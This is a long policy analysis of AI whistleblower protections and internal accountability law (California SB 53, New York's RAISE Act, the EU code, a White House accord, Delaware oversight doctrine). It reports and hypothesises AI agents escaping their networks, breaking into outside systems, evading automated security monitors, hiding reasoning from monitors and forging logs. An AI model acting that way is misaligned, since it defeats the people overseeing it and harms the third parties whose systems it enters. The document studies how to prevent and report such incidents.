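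In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

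In a more serious complaint to the SEC, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators and required them to give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained a copy of their letter to the SEC, wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August 2024 that he feared the agreements were stifling legally protected reports (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI published its first *Raising Concerns Policy* that October. The current policy contradicts the terms the whistleblowers described, which is an improvement whether or not their description was accurate.

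Google DeepMind had a similar dispute in autumn 2026, when British staff found that their contracts barred them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires but has not amended existing contracts. British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. One employee suspected that the clause existed to intimidate people. It could do so even if it were unenforceable, because few researchers will pay a lawyer to check whether it applies.

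### The warnings before July

Months before the intrusion into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI's policy recommends raising concerns this way, directly with people who can act on them. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times reported this on 29 September 2026, and DT Next republished the article as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

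The Times saw messages containing the warnings, so there is written evidence that somebody raised the issue. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures rests on the workers' accounts. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that executives had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company took all security reports seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He conceded "a need to move faster" and said the company had slowed some development. His published reply did not deny that the email exchange took place.

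The article does not identify the executives who answered the emails. Employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This doesn't establish that either man wrote the replies, but it suggests that a board committee should question them first.

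It is also unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack, since the test continued after the alert of 27 June. But if the company had taken the earlier emails seriously, it might have given those staff clearer instructions about when to stop.

The executives in this account heard the employees' concerns and carried on. Nobody alleges retaliation, and a ban on retaliation would not have stopped the executives from going ahead. Compliance might not have helped either, because it reviews whether the right decision makers have enough information. Senior executives had received the warning and made a decision, so Compliance could have concluded that the process had worked. In a disagreement like this, the engineer needs a right to put her warning before directors, together with the executive's reply.

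The evidence for a separate allegation is much weaker. A former OpenAI safety employee wrote in a Times opinion article, republished by DT Next, that the company had "allegedly pressured employees to limit investigation" into another incident involving its models. OpenAI disputes this. The writer names no witness and does not describe the pressure, and no first-hand account of it appears to be public. The incident is separate from the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had not disclosed it to members of Congress when they asked. It was probably the takeover of a German-language wiki by OpenAI's agents, which became public on 4 September. The allegation would become serious if someone produced the instruction or named the person who gave it.

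### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. A later Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account.

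The dispute grew out of an argument about how future models should reason. Some new designs could let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its chain of thought, which would leave investigators less evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

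OpenAI had put Korbak on the team that worked with Greenblatt and the other outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, which gave him another reason to talk to Greenblatt. The two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

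OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. On 9 October it was still defending the decision as a response to a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch quotes Balesni as saying the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch leads AIWI and campaigns for whistleblowers, so he is arguing for one side, though the quotation is specific.

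The published policy supports part of OpenAI's case, because it lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct and OpenAI says it had not approved Signal. An OpenAI spokeswoman said using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If many employees used Signal without punishment, the rule would explain little about why these three lost their jobs. OpenAI could address this by publishing, without names, how it has treated other staff who broke the rule.

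Wang says OpenAI told her that it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not pass it on. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so the public has no clear statement of what Wang did wrong.

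Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not identified the information it believes the three mishandled, who received it or what its investigation found. The researchers say they never got a written explanation of what information was involved. They have not published the authorisation that Balesni describes or a complete record of the chats, and deleted messages may make a complete record impossible. The disappearing messages gave OpenAI a ground for dismissal and may also have destroyed the best proof that the conversations were harmless.

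The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it because they were troublesome. An investigation that examined only their phones could show whether they broke the rule, but not why OpenAI enforced it. That would require the messages between the executives and security staff who decided to dismiss the researchers. The board committee that oversees safety should be able to read those messages, since it has an interest in whether safety staff will bring it bad news.

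Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI acted properly. An employee who talks to an evaluator cannot see the secret evidence against the three, so she cannot tell how her conversations differ from theirs. Korbak wants written rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would help OpenAI as much as its employees, because a clear breach is easier to punish fairly.

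### The letter from Congress

In October the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and urged it to work with outside safety organisations. On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

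In their letter, the lawmakers mentioned the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring. They wrote that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the warnings. This omission is less serious than a false statement would be, and whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails. If so, the warnings had not reached the people explaining the incident to Congress.

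The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, and Congress does not appear to have taken further action. A letter from individual members, unlike a subpoena, cannot compel an answer. California filed its suit over the Hugging Face attack three days after the deadline. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Because the suit concerns the attack, it may never establish why the three researchers lost their jobs.

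### What SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. Its special protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group.

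The on-call staff who investigated last summer's 27 June alert would probably have qualified. A programmer who noticed the agents' message board while checking why his software would not install probably would not have qualified, although he might have been the first to see the board. California's general whistleblower law would still protect him if he reported a suspected violation of law.

A covered employee who makes a report must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered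 employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation and any response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This last duty addresses the failure the Times described, because executives could no longer be the only people who knew about a warning. It would have worked only if the two employees had used the channel instead of email and met the other conditions.

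AIWI found that OpenAI's policy includes anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and outside reporting. OpenAI also opens its channel to all personnel, a wider group than the Act requires. But the policy doesn't include a commitment to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, or a separate process for complaints against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice without writing it down, so an employee who wants to report an executive has reason to ask how the complaint would be handled before submitting it.

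Proving the motive for a dismissal is usually the hardest part of a retaliation case. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove for a covered employee whose report qualifies. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

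### The federal bill

No equivalent federal law exists. Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

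The bill would cover more people than SB 53 because it includes current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. The contractors who rate Anthropic's models could use it, as could the programmer who saw the message board. It would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law involving AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The engineer would not have to identify a broken law if she could show that the company had ignored such a danger, which would address the main complaint in the 2024 open letter.

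### Sharing a design with an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher learns that her company plans to build a model that will hide most of its reasoning. She believes monitors will miss dangerous behaviour, but her manager disagrees, and she sends confidential details of the design to an evaluator at an outside organisation. This example is invented, and the researcher does more than Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they did, since all three deny sharing confidential information.

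Under SB 53, she would probably count as a covered employee if her job includes assessing severe risks. It is less certain that the design poses a specific and substantial danger. A model that is hard to monitor makes a catastrophe harder to prevent, but a court might want evidence of what this model could do. The larger problem is her choice of recipient, because an outside evaluator is not the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over her in the company. On its ordinary reading, SB 53 therefore does not protect this disclosure.

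The federal bill doesn't protect her while it is pending. If Congress passed it as introduced, she would have a better argument about the danger, because she could point to her manager's failure to respond. But the bill protects reports to government authorities, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them. It doesn't clearly protect reports to a private evaluator, even one the company has invited on site.

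She might still have a claim based on her earlier warning to her manager. SB 53 could protect that warning if it met the Act's conditions, and the company would break the law if it used the disclosure as an excuse to punish her for the warning. If it would have dismissed anyone who sent out the design, it would have a strong defence. She would be much safer sending the same details to the attorney general, if she reasonably believed they showed a danger covered by the Act. Federal trade secret law also gives her immunity for confiding a trade secret to a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator can often understand the design better than the attorney general or a lawyer can, but these protections don't cover disclosure to an evaluator.

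When conversations with evaluators are part of an employee's job, as Korbak's were, the company has to define what the employee may say. Whistleblower law is the wrong place to look for that permission. Even at Anthropic, the researcher would need approval before discussing the design with METR. A written rule at OpenAI or Anthropic could list the approved evaluators, subjects and channels. It could also name someone outside the researcher's chain of command who must answer a request for an exception within a few days. If that person said no, the researcher would at least have a dated refusal to take to the attorney general.

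## What laws and public commitments require

An attorney general who receives a report from inside a developer can usually act on it only if the company has broken a law. The AI laws passed since 2024 mostly require companies to publish plans, assess risks and report incidents. They rarely specify who inside the company is responsible for a failure, and the company pays any fines. Older company law and criminal law can hold individuals liable, but only under conditions that an AI escape may not meet.

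### The European Code's four responsibilities

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on internal responsibility. Companies sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

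Commitment 8 of the chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- Oversight of the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk, by a board committee or another independent body.
- Ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, and to the managers below them.
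- Support and monitoring of that work, by an executive such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance, which means checking that the process is adequate and reporting to the overseeing body. A head of internal audit might do this, with help from outside auditors.

The Code presumes that a company has met the commitment if it assigns the responsibilities in this way. For large companies, the executive who monitors the risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. The combined research and safety role reported at OpenAI in July 2026 would fail this condition if its holder were the only executive monitoring systemic risk. OpenAI could still comply by giving the monitoring to someone else, or by showing that a different arrangement meets the commitment, since companies don't have to rely on the presumption.

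This division suits restricted models well because the head of research would be responsible for an internal prototype from its first training run, and could not claim after an escape that the response was the safety department's job. But Commitment 8 does not list decision rights, so a chief risk officer could fit the Code's description exactly and still have to ask the head of research to stop a training run.

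The Code also lets companies set many of their own standards. Kwon and Casper point out that signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company could treat its internal network as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there. A company must give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the office mostly receives a high-level description of the company's processes. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider, though not its head of research, up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

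### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 deals with internal models more explicitly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A model can meet this definition even if the developer never releases it. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

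Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. According to the statute's text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the framework must cover:

- how the company protects unreleased weights from changes or transfers by people inside or outside it;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight;
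- the "internal governance practices" that ensure all of this happens.

The governance duty is one short line that prescribes no roles. It does not clearly require naming a person, so OpenAI's choice of a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as the responsible party may satisfy it.

A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, including one that weakens its rules, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

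It must also review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that the Act does not define "extensively". Anthropic's heavily used Model 2 would probably qualify, but the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face attack might not have, because it had few users. A test based on the amount of use can miss a dangerous model that only a small team uses.

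Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summary omits the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to check it. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, which protects the developer's secrets but leaves few officials who could notice an implausible summary.

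The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

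Any frontier developer, large or not, has 15 days from discovering such an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The reporting section of the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the report to state whether the incident involved internal use. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The bill, in a copy published by the law firm Sidley, also allows members of the public to report incidents, so the victim of an intrusion doesn't have to wait for the developer to act. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

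BillTrack50, a legislation tracking service, puts the Act's maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which a large developer can incur by failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty for not following the framework is the Act's most useful feature for internal accountability. For example, if a framework says that any on-call engineer may stop a run and that a named officer must approve the restart, California can enforce both promises for as long as they stay in the framework.

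### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, and New York has largely followed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act uses California's computing and revenue thresholds. Kwon and Casper, who wrote before the amendments were final, found that its provisions on internal use were nearly identical to California's and that both use the word "extensively" without defining it.

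New York's deadlines and registration rules are stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. Officials will be able to use the register to see which companies to question, but not which models those companies keep internal. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it may not cover a prototype that stays on servers in Texas and has users in San Francisco.

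Illinois has added a duty to undergo safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Unlike an incident report, an audit under the state's SB 315 could find a weakness before anything escapes. Its value for restricted models will depend on whether auditors may examine systems that no customer uses. The Illinois thresholds, deadlines and penalties may differ from those of the other two states.

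### An escape that injures nobody

In an invented case, a large American developer trains a coding model with more than 10^26 operations, and its staff, including some in Dublin and New York, use it every day for three months. The company never intends to release the model. In February 2027, one of the company's agents leaves its permitted network, breaks into a software supplier's servers and copies private code. The developer discovers this the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $2 million.

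| Law | Is the model covered? | Is a report due? | From whom, and to whom? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Contested, because the developer has not released it | Probably, if the model is covered | The provider, to the AI Office | Five days under the Code; "without undue delay" under the Act |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Not for the break-in alone; yes if the model's deception of its developer meets the Act's test | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
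| New York RAISE Act | Yes, if developed or operated partly in New York | Probably the same answer as in California | The developer, to the office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear |

Whether the EU AI Act's duty to report covers an unreleased model depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The Next Web, writing about the Hugging Face attack, argued that the duty begins only then, so it may not apply to OpenAI's unreleased prototype. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

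Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly. The Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", and Recital 97, a passage explaining the Act's purpose, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital helps a court interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself, so a court could still adopt The Next Web's narrower reading.

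On the invented facts, the broader reading seems better because the coding model, after three months of daily work in Dublin, is a working tool and no longer a prototype under test. OpenAI's research prototype is a harder case because it was still in training or evaluation when it broke out. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the European market, Sol's role could have triggered a report even if the prototype's did not.

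California's Act clearly covers the model, but the developer may not have to report the escape. Nobody was injured, and $2 million is far below the Act's $1 billion damage threshold for catastrophe. The remaining possible ground for a report is that the agent deceived the developer. Using a stolen password probably would not be enough. The developer would have to file a report if the agent also forged its logs to hide the intrusion from the developer's monitors, and the forgery showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge that risk, and it has an incentive to understate its model's abilities.

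The same question arises over the July attack. The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies while making less effort to avoid humans. That looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were taking a hacking test, but the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI's own controls.

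A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a wider rule. It counted the escape of model weights, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Someone would still have had to judge the risk, but would not have needed to find an injury or a deception first. This is a better test for escapes, because regulators would learn of some harmless ones before a similar failure hurt somebody.

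States can investigate a developer even when no AI law requires it to report an incident. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the July attack, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web. California's suit treats OpenAI's alleged failures as a public nuisance, a much older legal claim that does not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

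### When directors and officers can be liable

An employee who deliberately uses a model to break into a supplier's network can face prosecution, just as she could if she used ordinary software. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct an investigation can also be prosecuted. It is much harder to hold someone liable for failing to prevent an escape, and no court appears to have held a director or officer responsible for one.

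In Delaware, where both OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are incorporated, the main civil claim against directors for failed oversight comes from the 1996 decision *In re Caremark*. It does not cover companies incorporated elsewhere. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, the shareholder who sues must show bad faith, so directors who made an honest but poor effort are not liable.

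Most of these claims fail, but some of the exceptions involve safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was "mission critical" for the company, yet the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. In 2021 a court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

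A shareholder could argue that control of powerful models is just as central to an AI developer. If the board had never asked for a report on the models that only employees use, *Marchand* would support the claim. If a committee had received monthly reports and misjudged one of them, the claim would probably fail.

The closest precedent is less encouraging for shareholders. Hackers put malicious code into software made by SolarWinds, and thousands of its customers installed it. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware judge dismissed their claim in 2022 because the facts did not show bad faith. He stressed that the company had not broken any law and that the directors had at least assigned the subject to committees.

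SB 53 could make such a suit easier to bring, because Delaware's courts are much more willing to find a breach when directors ignored legal duties than when they misjudged a business risk. Before 2026, a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework would usually have been a bad decision, but for a large developer it can now also violate Californian law. Directors who knew about the failure and did nothing would have more trouble defending that as a business judgement.

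Delaware has also extended these duties to officers. In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that the company's former head of human resources owed a duty of oversight within his area of responsibility. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and must not consciously ignore warning signs there. The claim later failed on other grounds, and another decision that year confirmed that plaintiffs must prove that officers, like directors, acted in bad faith.

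Such a claim would rely on warnings like those emailed to OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring. But the executives' reply suggests that they weighed the warnings and disagreed, which could be a poor decision without being bad faith. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if an officer knew the monitoring broke a legal duty and told staff to continue anyway.

Even a successful suit would do little for the supplier in the invented case, because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They must usually also explain why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. But Delaware generally sets no minimum stake, so once Anthropic's shares are listed, someone with a small holding could bring such a suit, at far less cost than enforcing the terms of Anthropic's trust.

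Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors can criminally charge an executive who neither took part in an offence nor knew about it. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case about mislabelled and adulterated drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat infestation in a company warehouse. The government has to show that the executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

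The doctrine applies mainly to public welfare statutes, which regulate products or activities that can endanger many people who cannot protect themselves. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which all three cases arose, does not require proof of intent for its basic offences. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act expressly allow prosecutors to charge responsible corporate officers, although many offences under these acts require negligence or knowledge.

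None of the AI laws discussed here gives prosecutors a similar offence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on civil penalties against companies, and the main federal law against hacking requires intentional or knowing conduct. If a model broke into a supplier's systems without anyone intending it, the developer's executives would therefore be hard to prosecute. A legislature could change this by making it an offence to operate a restricted model without basic containment. The standard in *Park* would suit an accountable officer, because it ties liability to the power to prevent harm. It would also give executives a reason to insist on getting that power in writing, though it might deter good candidates from the job.

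### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Greg Brockman, its president, signed for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

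- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team, which the company must "empower", ensures that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
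- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord covers restricted models better than the state laws do in one respect. Its controls apply during training, so they would have covered OpenAI's prototype long before anyone could have considered releasing it. An unintended break-in is also a failure under the accord, even if no one is injured.

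The accord assigns responsibility in less detail than the European Code. It describes people who check controls and directors who oversee them, but no executive who is responsible for the risk. It does not specify what makes an auditor or a committee independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing. The published terms would not clearly stop Anthropic from offering Accenture's paid work as its external assessment.

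Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text contains no penalty, deadline or complaints process. If xAI never appoints a board committee, neither the government nor a rival can use the accord to make it do so. Companies that did not sign, including Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the meeting, have made no commitments under it.

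A company that breaks a promise it signed at the White House could still face legal consequences, because of what it later says or publishes rather than the signature itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer would be taking a risk if it advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. Investors could bring a claim against a listed company that misled them about such an audit. In California, a large developer that copied the four layers into its published framework would have to follow them or face a penalty.

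### The case for promises and the case for law

The best argument for the accord is that six companies that compete fiercely, and whose leaders disagree about the danger, accepted the same outline in one day, while Congress still has not passed an equivalent law. Mark Zuckerberg presented the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

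Voluntary rules are also easier to correct than laws. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they can change a monitoring rule within weeks of an incident. SB 53's definition of an incident will not cover some escapes until lawmakers amend it. Staff may be franker with an evaluator if an honest answer cannot lead to a fine.

A company can quickly abandon a voluntary rule, and is most likely to when the rule becomes expensive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer that pauses a run while its rivals continue bears the burden of caution alone. A law spreads that burden across all of them and also applies to companies that would never have signed a voluntary commitment.

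A law can also reduce the antitrust risk that the accord creates. Rivals who meet to agree on standards may face antitrust claims, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A company that slows down because a statute requires it has a much better defence than one that agreed with its competitors to slow down.

Existing laws are weaker than this argument suggests. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The European maximum is 3%, or $600 million for the same developer. A delayed release could easily cost such a company more than $1 million, so the Californian penalty will deter it mainly through publicity. Wider powers to demand information may not help much with internal models. The federal Artificial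 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials demand code and model weights. But as Kwon and Casper observe, officials have to know whom to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that never leaves its developer's custody.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. California has passed laws to create a validation process for AI auditors, which could provide the independence standard that the accord lacks.

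The accord's signatories wrote that it might make sense to put these steps into law "over time", and that they would carry them out whether or not they were required to. Each large developer among them could show that it means this before Congress acts, by adding the four layers to its California framework and naming the board committee and the auditor. The attorney general could then hold the developer to those commitments.

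## Proposed ways to organise internal control

Most AI laws leave a developer free to decide who inside it controls a restricted model. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, has proposed that AI companies adopt three lines of defence and an internal audit department, two connected arrangements from corporate risk management. An inspector general with access to every team would be a stronger overseer, but the closest published proposal is for a government project. Britain's rules for senior bankers and America's rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens offer comparisons from outside AI, since both make named people responsible for a risky activity.

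### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Banks and many other large companies use three lines of defence to divide the work of managing risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts this model to AI companies. Researchers and product teams form the first line, because they create the risk and must manage it. The second line, which includes the risk management and compliance teams, gives them expert help and challenges their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

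At a research laboratory, first-line responsibility starts with the senior researcher leading a project and extends up to the executive in charge of research. Schuett advises against splitting that executive's responsibility between two people. In the second line, a chief risk officer is accountable for the company's process for finding and reducing risks.

Internal audit here means a department led by a chief audit executive. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer reports the level of risk to the board, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report. Professional standards give the board the final say on appointing and removing the chief audit executive, so the CEO should not be able to do either alone.

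The department is supposed to have unrestricted access to company information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes organisation charts, staff interviews, logs and code. Auditors would examine the models, the systems around them and the decisions of the people in charge, because an audit of governance alone can miss a technical failure. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited known security flaws it had left unrepaired.

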